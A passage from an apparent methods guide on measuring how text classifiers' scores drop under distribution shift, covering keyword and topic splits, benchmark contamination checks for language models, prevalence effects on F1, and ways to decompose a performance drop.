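Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, wanted to know whether neural classifiers work out the meaning of a text or just pick out telling words. They used three collections: about 1.1 million scientific abstracts in 127 subject categories, about 2.5 million film reviews in five grades, and a standard set of about 50,000 film reviews that are either positive or negative. They split each collection twice, once at random and once so that training and test texts had no keywords in common. The keyword split works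 as follows:

1. Train a naive Bayes classifier on the whole collection, including the future test texts, using phrases of one to five words.
2. For each class, pick the phrases with the highest weights, after dividing each weight by the lowest weight the same phrase has in any class. The list starts at 1,500 phrases per class for the reviews and 150 for the abstracts.
3. Draw a graph for each class that links every keyword to every document containing it.
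4. Find the graph's connected components, which are groups of keywords and documents that one can reach from each other by following links. The largest component becomes the training set and all the others become the test set.
5. If the test set is too small, shorten the keyword list and start again.

Two documents that share a keyword belong to the same component, so the split can't separate them. In the port city, a single article that mentions both Dock Square and Harbour Front would put every article that mentions either place in the same component. A long list of common keywords can therefore put nearly all the documents in one component, so the list may have to be shortened.

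The table gives accuracy in per cent on the random split, then on the keyword split, with the gap in brackets. Deep Sets is a small network that ignores word order.

| Classifier | Reviews, two classes | Reviews, five grades | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.8 → 79.3 (10.5) | 54.9 → 41.6 (13.3) | 57.6 → 40.4 (17.2) |
| Logistic regression | 90.5 → 80.6 (9.9) | 60.0 → 41.9 (18.1) | 65.2 → 40.6 (24.6) |
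| Deep Sets | 88.2 → 79.6 (8.6) | 52.0 → 46.8 (5.2) | 55.7 → 37.9 (17.8) |
| BiLSTM | 91.4 → 83.1 (8.3) | 64.8 → 48.9 (15.9) | 67.8 → 46.5 (21.3) |
| BiLSTM, random embeddings | 89.7 → 84.1 (5.6) | 62.8 → 51.4 (11.4) | 67.5 → 48.7 (18.8) |
| BiLSTM, adaptive word dropout | 91.2 → 86.0 (5.2) | 64.0 → 52.6 (11.4) | 67.2 → 49.1 (18.1) |

(The paper prints 18.9 for the BiLSTM's gap on the five-grade reviews, but its own scores give 15.9.)

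Every classifier was less accurate on the keyword split than on the random split, in every collection. On the abstracts, logistic regression beat naive Bayes by 7.6 points on the random split but by only 0.2 on the keyword split, so nearly all of its advantage depended on familiar keywords. On the five-grade reviews, Deep Sets scored below both classifiers on the random split but above both on the keyword split.

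The fifth row shows the effect of random embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside a neural network. Sachan and colleagues looked for strong keyword phrases only in the training texts, replaced one random word in these phrases with a placeholder, and gave the placeholder a new random embedding at each occurrence. The network could therefore learn nothing from the placeholder and had to rely on the surrounding words.

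On the keyword split, this raised the BiLSTM's accuracy by 2.2 points on the abstracts, 2.5 on the five-grade reviews and 1.0 on the two-class reviews. It also lowered accuracy on the random split, by 0.3, 2.0 and 1.7 points respectively. On the two-class reviews, the gap therefore narrowed mostly because accuracy fell on familiar keywords. Adaptive word dropout did better. It hides random words during training, favoring those whose embeddings the algorithm is adjusting most. On the two-class reviews, it gained 2.9 points on the keyword split and lost 0.2 on the random one. Most of the gap still remained on all three collections.

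A large gap means that a classifier depends on particular phrases, but it doesn't show that those phrases are spurious, because the split removes sound and spurious keywords alike. The test keywords include "worst experience" for the lowest grade of film review and "search engines" for papers on information retrieval, and a sensible reader would use both.

Two other details affect the comparison. Sachan and colleagues trained the initial embeddings on the training and test texts together, which gave the neural classifiers, but not logistic regression, some information about how the test keywords are used. The splits also differed in text length. For the two-class reviews, training texts averaged 290 words and test texts 254 in the keyword split, compared with 234 and 228 in the random split. This is probably because longer reviews contain more keywords and are more likely to end up in the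 largest component.

### Topic leakage

A topic split works only if the test topics are new to the classifier. If restaurants are a training topic and cooking is a test topic, the classifier can still use much of the food vocabulary it has learned. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) call this topic leakage in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*. Authorship verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. The classifier should rely on style, so testers use new topics to check that it doesn't rely on subject matter.

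Leakage can make a drop look smaller and also change which classifier looks best. In an invented example, detector A correctly classifies 92% of articles on familiar topics and 60% on new ones, while detector B correctly classifies 80% and 76%. If all the test articles are on new topics, B leads by 16 points. If 60% of the supposedly new articles are in effect on familiar topics, A scores 79.2% and B 78.4%. A is now slightly ahead, and its drop has shrunk from 32 points to 12.8.

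Sawatphol and colleagues studied fan fiction, where the topic label is the film, book or series a story is based on. In random samples of 70 topics, the most similar pairs of training and test topics included *X-Men: Evolution* with *X-Men: The Movie*, and *Star Wars* with *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*. The topics in each pair have many of the same characters despite their different labels.

Their remedy is a sampling method called HITS, which represents each text by an embedding and each topic by the average of its texts' embeddings. It first selects the topic least similar to all the others, then keeps adding the remaining topic with the lowest leakage score. This score is a topic's mean similarity to the chosen topics multiplied by its highest similarity to any one of them. Including the highest similarity makes the method less likely to add a topic that closely matches one chosen topic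 but differs from the rest. With 70 topics, the average highest similarity between training and test topics was 0.862 with HITS, compared with 0.922 in random samples.

The effect on scores was small. Sawatphol and colleagues made one model rely on topic by masking the most frequent words, such as "the" and "are", which left mainly content words. Its overall score, an average of four measures, fell from 0.874 on random topics to 0.852 on HITS topics. PPM, a compression-based method, fell from 0.926 to 0.913, and a method that compares short strings of characters fell from 0.927 to 0.926. Only the first two drops were statistically significant. The topic-based model still scored 0.852 on HITS topics, so HITS can't have removed most of the information it uses.

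PPM and the character method were practically tied on random topics. Across five random samples, each had the better average rank in two, and they tied in the other. The character method was clearly ahead on HITS topics, but a tester who drew a single random sample could easily have chosen PPM.

Sawatphol and colleagues also claim that reducing leakage makes rankings more stable in general, which is less certain. The average correlation between rankings on different test portions was 0.92 for HITS and between 0.81 and 0.89 for the random samples. But as they increased the number of HITS topics from 50 to 100, topic similarity rose steadily while stability varied with no clear pattern. They also propose measuring a model's reliance on topic by the difference between its random and HITS scores. By that measure, a neural model called O2D2, whose score fell by 0.023, would rely on topic slightly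 more than the model designed to rely on it, whose score fell by 0.022. However, O2D2's scores varied so much between test portions that its drop may be due to chance.

Text length and the amount of training data can also change rankings. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, compared authorship verifiers on German stories, reviews and forum posts from one website. They kept training and test authors separate and reduced leakage within pairs by, for example, never pairing two reviews of the same story by one author. On the full data, Gemma, a fine-tuned language model, was best on every test set. When they made every text 500 words long and every training set the same small size, other methods came first on all three single-genre sets, though not by a significant margin.

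The same study also splits its data by time, dividing 2004 to 2025 into four periods and testing on each after training on the other three. Scores differed between periods but didn't get steadily worse towards the present. This is only weak evidence that changes over time don't hurt a classifier, because for three of the four test periods the training data included later texts, which a classifier in real use would never have.

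### Natural and constructed shifts

Moving to next year's newspaper or another country's newspaper is a natural shift. A user might actually get the score measured on such a set, but many things change together. In a constructed shift, the tester selects or edits texts to change one thing. Sachan and colleagues argue that their keyword split resembles real life, because a scientific discovery brings new terms into an existing field. Discoveries do bring some new terms, but no field replaces all its keywords at once.

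Selecting from natural data by a rule is a compromise. Madras and Zemel did this with photographs in a benchmark called NOOCH, for "naturally-occurring out-of-context challenge sets". The task is to say whether a given object, such as an airplane, is in the picture. A hard positive shows the object in an unusual context, and a hard negative shows its usual context without the object. Madras and Zemel compared two definitions of context:

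- Under the co-occurrence definition, context means other objects that usually appear with the target and take up more of the picture, such as sky for an airplane. A photograph taken inside an airplane is a hard positive because it shows no sky.
- Under the gist definition, context means the overall scene. Madras and Zemel turned each photograph's captions into an embedding and compared it with the average for training photographs that contain the object. An airplane in a strange scene is a hard positive under this definition even if there is plenty of sky.

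Madras and Zemel set the thresholds so that both definitions gave the same number of hard examples. For nearly all of 171 objects, the classifiers' average error was higher on hard examples than on ordinary ones under both definitions. But the definitions select different photographs, and they found that such design choices can change conclusions about how well a method performs on hard examples. The benchmark also favours the first definition, because its 12 objects are those for which co-occurrence made the most difference.

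In the port city, the co-occurrence version would include protest articles that don't name Dock Square or Harbour Front, and articles that name them but report something else, such as work to repave the square. The gist version would include protest articles that read unlike the usual ones, perhaps one about a silent vigil at a hospital. A detector could pass one test and fail the other, so a claim that it is "robust to context" is of little use unless the tester specifies which context.

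The country split also lacks hard negatives that mention Dock Square. Foreign newspapers never mention the square, so testing on them can show that the detector misses protests when the name is absent, but not that the name triggers false alarms. To check for false alarms, the tester needs articles from the port city or a challenge set with the name written in.

It seems best to use both kinds of test. A natural shift gives an idea of how much performance a user might lose, and a constructed shift can then show whether a particular cue is responsible.

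### When a model may have seen both test sets

A tester who trains a naive Bayes classifier knows every text it has learned from, which isn't the case with a large language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that in-domain and out-of-domain data become harder to tell apart as pretraining collections cover more of the internet, and that vendors often don't name their sources. A model's pretraining data may therefore include both the Indian and the Chinese articles.

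*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact contamination, where the training data contain copies of test examples, from domain-level contamination, where they contain other examples from the same distribution, such as another random split of the same benchmark. A null context has domain-level contamination by design, because the classifier trains on the same corpus. But exact copies would spoil the null context, and either kind of contamination would weaken the cross-context set. Prior exposure to only the cross-context set would tend to make the measured drop too small, while exposure to only the null-context test texts would tend to make it too large. If the model was exposed to both, the error could go either way.

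Where the pretraining data are public, a tester can search them for the test examples. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search tool covering 45.6 terabytes of text. Its contamination check cuts each test example into overlapping 50-character strings and counts how many occur in the data. An example is clean if fewer than 20% of its strings occur, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious in between. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, 40.1% of the sampled passages were dirty in one large collection and 2.7% in a web crawl from early 2025. None of the 24 benchmarks in the study is a topic or sentiment classification set, but the method would work on news articles without change. It misses paraphrases and even text whose capitalization has changed.

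If the training data are secret but the tester can see the probabilities the model gives to words, the tester can use CoDeC, a method from *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025). It measures the probability the model gives each text, first on its own and then with another text from the same dataset placed before it. The added text usually raises the probability if the dataset is unfamiliar to the model and tends to lower it if the dataset is familiar. The contamination score is the share of texts that become less probable. Scores above 80% suggest contamination. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so Zawalski and colleagues advise comparing several models on the same dataset. About 100 texts are enough for a stable estimate.

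A tester could run CoDeC on the null context and the cross-context and compare the two scores. The tester has to do this before any fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on a dataset pushed that dataset's score above 90%. A high score also doesn't prove that the model saw the test set itself. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of a benchmark, the CoDeC score was also high for unseen questions from that benchmark.

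Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, checked two classification benchmarks for contamination: SST-2, film-review sentences from 2013, and LIAR2, political statements from 2024 with six grades of truthfulness. They questioned each model about the benchmark's topic, general properties, texts and labels, and combined the results into a risk score from 0 to 100%. On SST-2, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, whose training data are secret, scored 67.6%, while InstructLM, which was trained on a filtered public collection, scored 0%. Büyüköz's second experiment also used film-review sentences like these as its null context, so a current language model might well have an unfair advantage there.

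The risk score is hard to use to correct accuracy. Xu and colleagues multiply accuracy by one minus the risk, which lowers a smaller Qwen2.5 model's score on SST-2 from 92.86% to 46.43%. That is below chance for two classes, and they say the adjusted figure isn't the model's true accuracy. They also deliberately trained InstructLM on benchmark texts. When they included the texts but not the labels, the larger version's accuracy on SST-2 rose from 29.17% to 94.56%. The starting score is so far below chance that the model probably wasn't answering in the expected form, so part of the rise may come from learning to do so.

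*Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) notes that, for closed models that give no probabilities, there is little firm evidence of contamination to check any contamination test against. It is safer to build both sets from articles published after the model's training data end. If only the Chinese set were new, comparing it with an old Indian set would mix the effect of the country with the effect of the model having seen the articles before.

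### A checklist for the dataset card

A dataset card is a short document that describes a dataset for its users. For a cross-context test it should describe both test sets side by side and give:

- the suspected cue, and how often it occurs in each class in the training data and in both test sets
- the rule that assigned texts to each set, including any keyword list
- the sources, countries and dates, and how the collectors found the texts
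- the labelling manual, who applied it, and how often annotators agreed on each set
- the number of texts, the prevalence and the typical length in each class
- the method for finding duplicates, and how many texts it removed
- the mean and highest topic similarity between the training data and each test set
- any known difference between the sets apart from the suspected cue
- for a pretrained model, the date when its training data end and the result of a contamination check on each set

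## Calculating the drop and ruling out other causes

### Absolute and relative drops

The port-city detector's drop of 0.256 in macro-F1 is an absolute drop, the null-context score minus the cross-context score. The relative drop is the same loss as a percentage of the null-context score:

relative drop = 100 × (null − cross) / null

For the port-city detector, this comes to 28%.

The two measures can rank classifiers differently, because the same drop is a bigger share of a lower score. The table shows five systems from the competition run by Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues, and an imaginary program that labels every article "other".

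| System | India | China | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LevelUp Research | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 22% |
| Be-LISI | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 34% |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 41% |
| SSNCSE1 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 61% |
| CIC-NLP | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 15% |
| Always "other" | 0.44 | 0.49 | −0.05 | −11% |

SSNCSE1 lost less than Be-LISI and the baseline in absolute terms, but it has by far the largest relative drop.

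The scores in the last row follow from the class proportions. The program labels every article as non-protest, so its F1 for the protest class is zero. For the non-protest class, its recall is 1 and its precision is that class's share of the test set, which is 0.78 in India and 0.95 in China. This gives F1 scores of 0.877 and 0.974, and averaging each with zero gives macro-F1 scores of 0.438 and 0.487.

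This useless program has the best drop in the table, since its score rises. CIC-NLP's small drop is also misleading. It beat the program by 0.15 on India but by only 0.01 on China, so it lost nearly all of its advantage. A weak classifier can have a small drop because its score was already low. The baseline also ended up level with the program on China, though we can't tell from its macro-F1 alone whether it labelled everything "other" or found a few protests and raised some false alarms.

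Büyüköz reports the average of the two scores beside each drop, because a classifier can have a smaller drop and still score lower on both sets. Frozen ELMo with 150 tokens had the smallest relative drop on protest news, 5.8%. Frozen DistilBERT with a BiLSTM and 256 tokens dropped by 7%, but it scored higher on both sets, with an average of 0.813 compared with 0.790 for ELMo. If a classifier will be used only on Chinese news, the Chinese score matters most.

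The relative drop also depends on whether it is calculated from accuracy or error rate. The port-city detector's accuracy falls from 93.5% to 82%, a relative drop of 12%, but its error rate nearly triples, from 6.5% to 18%. Publishing both raw scores is safest because readers can then calculate whichever drop they want.

### How a rarer class lowers F1

Protests make up 22% of the Indian test set and 5% of the Chinese one. This difference alone would lower F1 for the protest class. The thesis doesn't give the size of this drop, but its published figures are enough for a rough estimate.

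Let π be the prevalence, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of other articles that the classifier calls protests. Then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

F1 = 2πr / (πr + π + (1 − π)f)

The rates r and f are each calculated within a single class, so they need not change when protests become rarer. Precision and F1 do change, because more of the articles can trigger false alarms and fewer are about protests.

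Frozen DistilBERT with 256 tokens had an F1 of 0.75 for protests on India. Suppose its precision and recall were both 0.75:

1. On India, the protests it finds are 0.22 × 0.75 = 0.165 of all articles. For a precision of 0.75, false alarms must be a third of that, or 0.055.
2. Other articles make up 0.78 of the set, so the false-positive rate is 0.055 / 0.78, or about 7.1%.
3. On China, with the same rates, the protests it finds are 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375 of all articles, and false alarms are 0.95 × 0.0705 = 0.067.
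4. Precision is therefore 0.0375 / 0.1045 = 0.36. With recall still at 0.75, F1 is 0.49.

DistilBERT actually scored 0.56, so on this assumption it did better on China than the change in prevalence alone would predict. But the thesis doesn't report precision and recall separately, and other pairs of values also give an F1 of 0.75 on India:

| Precision on India | Recall on India | False-positive rate | Precision on China | F1 on China |
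|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.67 | 3.3% | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 7.1% | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 0.67 | 0.85 | 11.8% | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The observed 0.56 is within this range, so the rarity of protests could explain the whole 25% relative drop in DistilBERT's protest-class F1 without any spurious cues.

The next table repeats the calculation for several models, assuming equal precision and recall on India each time.

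| Model | Protest F1, India | Expected on China from prevalence alone | Observed on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| BERT, frozen, 150 tokens | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| ELMo, fine-tuned, 150 tokens | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ELMo, frozen, 256 tokens | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| DistilBERT, frozen, 256 tokens | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

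Only the support vector machine did clearly worse than expected.

In the product reviews, by contrast, positive reviews go from 50% of the null-context set to 64% of the cross-context set, a small change between two common classes. A classifier that gets 22% of each class wrong would have a macro-F1 of 0.78 on the film reviews and 0.77 on the customer reviews. If it made more errors on one class than on the other, the second figure could be a few hundredths higher or lower. The observed scores run from 0.57 for naive Bayes to 0.756 for the best version of BERT, so prevalence explains very little of the larger drops.

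### Comparing the test sets at equal prevalence

A tester who has the classifier's predictions can correct for prevalence directly. The simplest way is to report two error rates for each test set: the share of protest articles missed and the share of other articles falsely flagged.

One can even estimate these rates for the thesis. For each test set, Büyüköz gives a macro-F1, a protest-class F1 and the prevalence, which are enough to solve for recall and the false-positive rate. The published scores are rounded averages over five runs, so the results are only approximate:

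| Model (frozen, 256 tokens) | Recall, India | Recall, China | False-positive rate, India | False-positive rate, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.78 | 0.58 | 8% | 3% |
| ELMo | 0.79 | 0.47 | 9% | 2% |

Both models missed more protests on China but raised fewer false alarms, and the two changes partly cancel out in F1. This would be expected if the models generally gave Chinese articles lower protest scores, making the old decision threshold too strict. It also fits the suspicion that DistilBERT beat ELMo on the protest class partly by predicting "protest" more readily.

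Signal detection theory offers a rough way to tell a stricter threshold from a worse classifier. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between the curves' centres, measured in standard deviations, describes how well the classifier separates the classes at any threshold. This distance comes to between 2.0 and 2.2 for both models in both countries. If the bell-curve assumption is roughly right, DistilBERT and ELMo separated protests from other news about as well in Chinese news as in Indian news, and most of their drop came from prevalence and the threshold. Checking this properly would require the models' scores for individual articles.

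Another remedy is to reweight the cross-context set to the prevalence of the null context. Each Chinese protest article would count 0.22 / 0.05 = 4.4 times and each other article 0.78 / 0.95 = 0.82 times. With the estimated rates above, protest-class F1 on China would be about 0.69 for DistilBERT and 0.61 for ELMo. The relative drop would shrink from 25% to about 8% for DistilBERT and from 30% to about 18% for ELMo. Büyüköz wondered whether DistilBERT would still look better with balanced classes. The estimate suggests that, at these thresholds, it would at least look better with 22% protest articles, because misses lower F1 more when protests are more common.

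Reweighting doesn't correct a badly placed threshold. It also amplifies random error, because there are only 90 Chinese protest articles and each one would count more than four times.

Threshold-free measures avoid both problems to some extent. The best known is AUC, the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen protest article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other article, so it doesn't depend on the prevalence or the threshold. But users have to pick a threshold, and a classifier with an unchanged AUC may still fail badly at the old threshold. AUC also averages over false-positive rates that nobody would accept, and when protests are rare, precision can be low even if AUC is high. The area under the curve of precision against recall is more informative about rare classes, but it changes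 with prevalence, so it can't replace the correction.

### Source drop and target drop

Even at equal prevalence, one test set can be harder than the other. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) demonstrates this with simulated data. Some of the predictors came from the target distribution itself, so they had no mismatch with the test data. Their accuracy and AUC still changed as the shift grew, because the task became easier or harder.

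Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, take this into account by adding a third score. Besides training on the source and testing on both domains, they train the same kind of model on the target and test it there. This gives three differences:

- Source drop = source-trained score on the source − source-trained score on the target
- Target drop = target-trained score on the target − source-trained score on the target
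- In-domain difference = source-trained score on the source − target-trained score on the target

The source drop is the usual drop from null context to cross-context. Adding the other two differences cancels the target-trained score, so:

source drop = target drop + in-domain difference

(The paper's appendix rearranges this equation with the wrong sign, so it's better to use the version above.)

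Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. The drop is 15 points in both cases. But a model trained on B scores only 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores only 70 on C. On B, the model from A is 5 points short of what training on B would achieve. On C, it is 5 points better than a model trained there. Calderon and colleagues name four scenarios by the signs of the two drops, and complete the example with a model from C that scores 70 at home and 85 elsewhere:

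| Scenario | Shift | Source in-domain | Cross-domain | Target in-domain | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Observed | A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| Unobserved | C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| No challenge | C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

The unobserved scenario is easy to miss because the score rises after the shift, so there is little reason to look for a problem. Training on the new domain would have produced an even higher score.

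A model trained on another domain can beat one trained on the target domain, which makes the target drop negative. Calderon and colleagues suggest imagining a model trained on elementary maths problems and tested on graduate ones. It can solve the few warm-up questions in the test, while a model trained only on graduate problems may learn nothing because they are too hard. Chance can also make the target drop negative when the domains hardly differ.

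To measure both drops, Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark of seven tasks, each with five or six domains. The tasks are sentiment analysis, aspect-based sentiment analysis (finding which feature of a product a reviewer likes or dislikes), natural language inference, question answering, question generation, summarisation and title writing. The domains are mostly topics, such as reviews of books, beauty products and airlines. Every domain within a task has the same amount of training data, so each can serve as source or target. The study covers more than 14,000 domain shifts and 21 models from 2023 or earlier, 12 of them fine-tuned and nine prompted with a few examples.

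They also kept class proportions equal across domains, then relaxed this for question answering. In the controlled version, 20% of questions in every domain had no answer. In the natural version, the share varied from 5% to 40%. The average drop in the natural version was still below one point for all seven models in this experiment, but for six of them the worst source drop was more than twice as large as in the controlled version. Shifts to easier and harder domains cancelled out in the average, so changes in class proportions can affect a comparison of one pair of domains much more than an average over many.

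Their main finding about measurement is that a large source drop often reflects a harder target. For fine-tuned models, the in-domain difference explained at least 75% of the variation in source drops in five of the seven tasks, and over 90% in three of those five. The cross-domain score tended to follow the target's in-domain score much more closely than the source's.

The two sentiment tasks, which are the closest to Büyüköz's product reviews, are exceptions. For these tasks, the in-domain difference explained only 34% and 27% of the variation in fine-tuned models' source drops. In plain sentiment analysis, the worst target drop was larger on average than the worst source drop (17.1 points against 13.2). So a harder target is in general a good explanation to check first, but a weaker one for fine-tuned sentiment classifiers.

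Calderon and colleagues also measured how much the domains' vocabularies differed. In sentiment analysis with fine-tuned models, this difference correlated at 0.73 with the target drop and 0.43 with the source drop. This supports their view that the target drop is the better measure of a failure to transfer, though the correlations were weak in most other tasks.

When a study uses every domain as both source and target, the average source drop and the average target drop are equal, because each in-domain score enters both averages equally often. The two averages can differ when a study tests only on hard targets. Calderon and colleagues give an invented example of six shifts in which the average source drop is 2.5 points over all shifts but 15 points over the three shifts to a harder domain. They argue that, for this reason, research on challenge sets has exaggerated how fragile language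 models are.

For the protest news, the target drop is unknown because the competition had no Chinese training articles. One could train on part of the 1,800 Chinese test articles and test on the rest, but four fifths of that set contain only 72 protest articles, compared with 754 in the Indian training set. The Chinese-trained model would probably score poorly because it had too little data, which would make the target drop look too small. A fair comparison would require cutting the Indian training set to the same size and share of protest articles, and accepting lower scores from both models.

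### Labels, length and data handling

A target-trained model shows how well a classifier can learn the target's labels, but not whether those labels mean the same thing as the source's. Suppose the foreign newspaper's annotators count petitions as protests, and 10 of its 40 protest articles are about petitions. A detector that applies the port city's definition perfectly would find the other 30 with no false alarms. Its F1 would be 0.857, a drop of 0.143, even though it made no errors under that definition. A target-trained model would learn to count petitions, so the target drop would be positive and look like a real failure to transfer. To rule this out, the tester can have the same people relabel a sample from both sets, without telling them which set each article came from, and compare their labels with the originals.

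The way articles are selected for annotation can affect the measured drop even when the annotation rules are the same. Büyüköz describes a filter that sent annotators any article that at least one of three classifiers had flagged as likely to be about a protest. This filter caught 97% of relevant articles, at 70% precision. Büyüköz doesn't specify in the thesis whether the filter was also used on Chinese news. If classifiers trained on Indian articles helped select the Chinese ones, they might have missed articles that described protests differently from the Indian ones, which would make the measured drop too small.

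Text length affects the drop because the model truncates long texts. With DistilBERT, raising the limit from 150 to 256 tokens increased macro-F1 by 0.029 on India and 0.044 on China, averaged over the four versions in the thesis. The average relative drop fell from 10.0% to 7.9%, so about a fifth of the drop at the shorter limit seems to come from truncation. A tester can check this by counting how many texts in each set exceed the limit, then scoring the shorter texts separately.

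Software faults can also cause a score drop. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish changes in the population from faults in the pipeline that prepares a model's inputs. Both can produce the same shift in the data, but only a fault can be fixed without changing the model. Their method reproduces each kind of change on older data with known labels to estimate the model's current performance and how much fixing the fault would improve it. In experiments with real datasets and simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved both estimates.

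The protest-news data went through a pipeline of this sort. For copyright reasons, the organisers gave teams web addresses and a program that downloaded each page and converted it to plain text. They knew of no failures apart from one participant in Iran who couldn't download the articles. Still, if a converter leaves menus or advertisements in the text of one newspaper and not another, the classifier's input shifts in a way that no reader of the newspapers would notice. Reading 20 or 30 converted texts from each source is a quick way to check for this.

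### Dividing a drop between inputs and labels

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to measure how much of a drop comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and labels. In one of their examples, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland.

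One can compare the input-label relation only for inputs that occur in both places. If Maryland has a group of people unlike anyone in West Virginia, errors on that group can't reveal whether similar people have different job prospects in the two states. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of an input in the source and the target, its weight in the shared distribution is proportional to:

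p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The method then goes from source to target in three steps, and the changes in error add up to the whole drop:

1. Keep the source's input-label relation and change the inputs from the source distribution to the shared one. Error rises if the target has more of the cases that were already hard in the source.
2. Keep the shared inputs and switch to the target's input-label relation. Error rises if the same inputs now tend to have different labels.
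3. Keep the target's relation and change the inputs from the shared distribution to the target one. Error rises if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

An invented example with only two kinds of article makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Kind of article | Share at home | Share abroad | Share in shared distribution | Error rate at home | Error rate abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
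| Town news | 80% | 20% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Labour disputes | 20% | 80% | 50% | 15% | 25% |

The detector's overall error rate is 7% at home and 21% abroad. The first step raises it from 7% to 10%, the second to 15%, and the third to 21%. So the different mix of articles (the first and third steps) accounts for 9 of the 14 points, and the changed relation (the second step) accounts for 5.

Real texts don't divide neatly into two kinds, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which corpus a text comes from. Suppose the two corpora have equal numbers of texts, and the classifier gives a text probability a of coming from the target. The text gets weight a if it is from the source and 1 − a if it is from the target, so texts that clearly belong to their own corpus get weights near zero. The method still needs some labelled target data, but much less than training a new model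 would.

The likely remedy depends on which step is large. If the first is large, reweighting the training data may be enough. If the second is large, the classifier needs new labels from the target or extra information about each input. If the third is large, it needs examples of the unfamiliar kinds of input.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data and satellite images. News articles would be more difficult, because place names would let the second classifier identify the country almost every time. The two corpora would then have almost no shared distribution, and the estimates would depend on a few unusual articles. To avoid this, the tester can replace the full input with something simpler. If the tester uses the label itself, the first and third steps measure the effect of prevalence. If the tester uses the classifier's internal representation of each text, a large second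 step means that the features the classifier extracts no longer predict the label as they did. A spurious cue would produce this result, but so would a change in the labelling rules.

The decomposition also requires a score that is an average over individual texts, such as accuracy. F1 isn't such an average, so the method can't decompose the macro-F1 drops in the protest-news study.

### Internal validity comes first

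All these corrections assume that the null-context score is valid. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* that testers should question that score before they look at any other test set. Medical researchers distinguish internal validity, which means an experiment shows what it claims about its own participants, from external validity, which means the result carries over to other people. If a trial gave healthier patients the drug and sicker ones the placebo, it makes little sense to ask whether its result would hold in another country.

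Their text example is a sentiment classifier trained on 500 customer emails from each of two companies. Company A has happier customers, and its emails contain the marker "FROM-ORG-A". A deep learning model reaches over 90% accuracy by relying on the marker, while a simpler model that looks for words like "great" reaches 75%. Significance tests would confirm that the first model scores higher, but concluding that it judges sentiment better would be wrong, even for these emails. If it then failed on a third company's emails, it would be a mistake to blame the new data, because the model was already relying on the marker.

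Elangovan and colleagues object to "out of distribution" as a standard explanation for failures because researchers seldom define the distribution and almost any text can count as outside it. They recommend first stating which population of texts the classifier is for. Their internal validity checks include spurious correlations and wrong labels in the data, the size and variety of the training set, and whether the test set can show what the model has learned. They admit some of these questions are hard to answer with current tools.

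They also suggest borrowing the idea of a control group. The tester pairs each test sentence with a slightly altered one, such as "The movie is good" and "The movie is bad", and gives credit only if the classifier gets both right. In their example, a classifier answers four of six sentences correctly (67%) but gets both right in only one of the three pairs (33%). The pair score isn't comparable with ordinary accuracy, because even a competent classifier has two chances to fail on each pair. It's most useful for comparing classifiers on the same pairs.

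Elangovan and colleagues' main case is BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, which they trained to find statements that one protein phosphorylates another (attaches a phosphate group to it). Its precision on the test set was 62.5%. Experts then checked 30 of its high-confidence predictions from outside the test set and found only 6 (20%) correct. The researchers found that surface patterns, such as how close together the protein names were, could reproduce many of BioBERT's answers, and they suggest that this may explain the drop.

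Precision depends on prevalence, and 12.5% of the test examples were positive. BioBERT flagged 24 test examples, 15 of them correctly, for a recall of 34% and a false-positive rate of 2.9%. If only 2% of examples were positive, the same rates would give a precision of about 19%, close to what the experts found. Such statements may well be that rare in biomedical abstracts at large. The true calculation is more complicated because the experts checked only high-confidence predictions, which should be more accurate than the rest. Still, the fall in precision alone isn't enough to conclude that the surface patterns caused it.

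The order that Elangovan and colleagues recommend is sensible when the tester already has a cue in mind, because a check within the original corpus takes less work than building a new test set and is easier to interpret. It can't be a strict rule, though, because many cues are not as obvious as a marker like "FROM-ORG-A" is once someone has seen it, and testers often go back and look for them after a bad score on another corpus.

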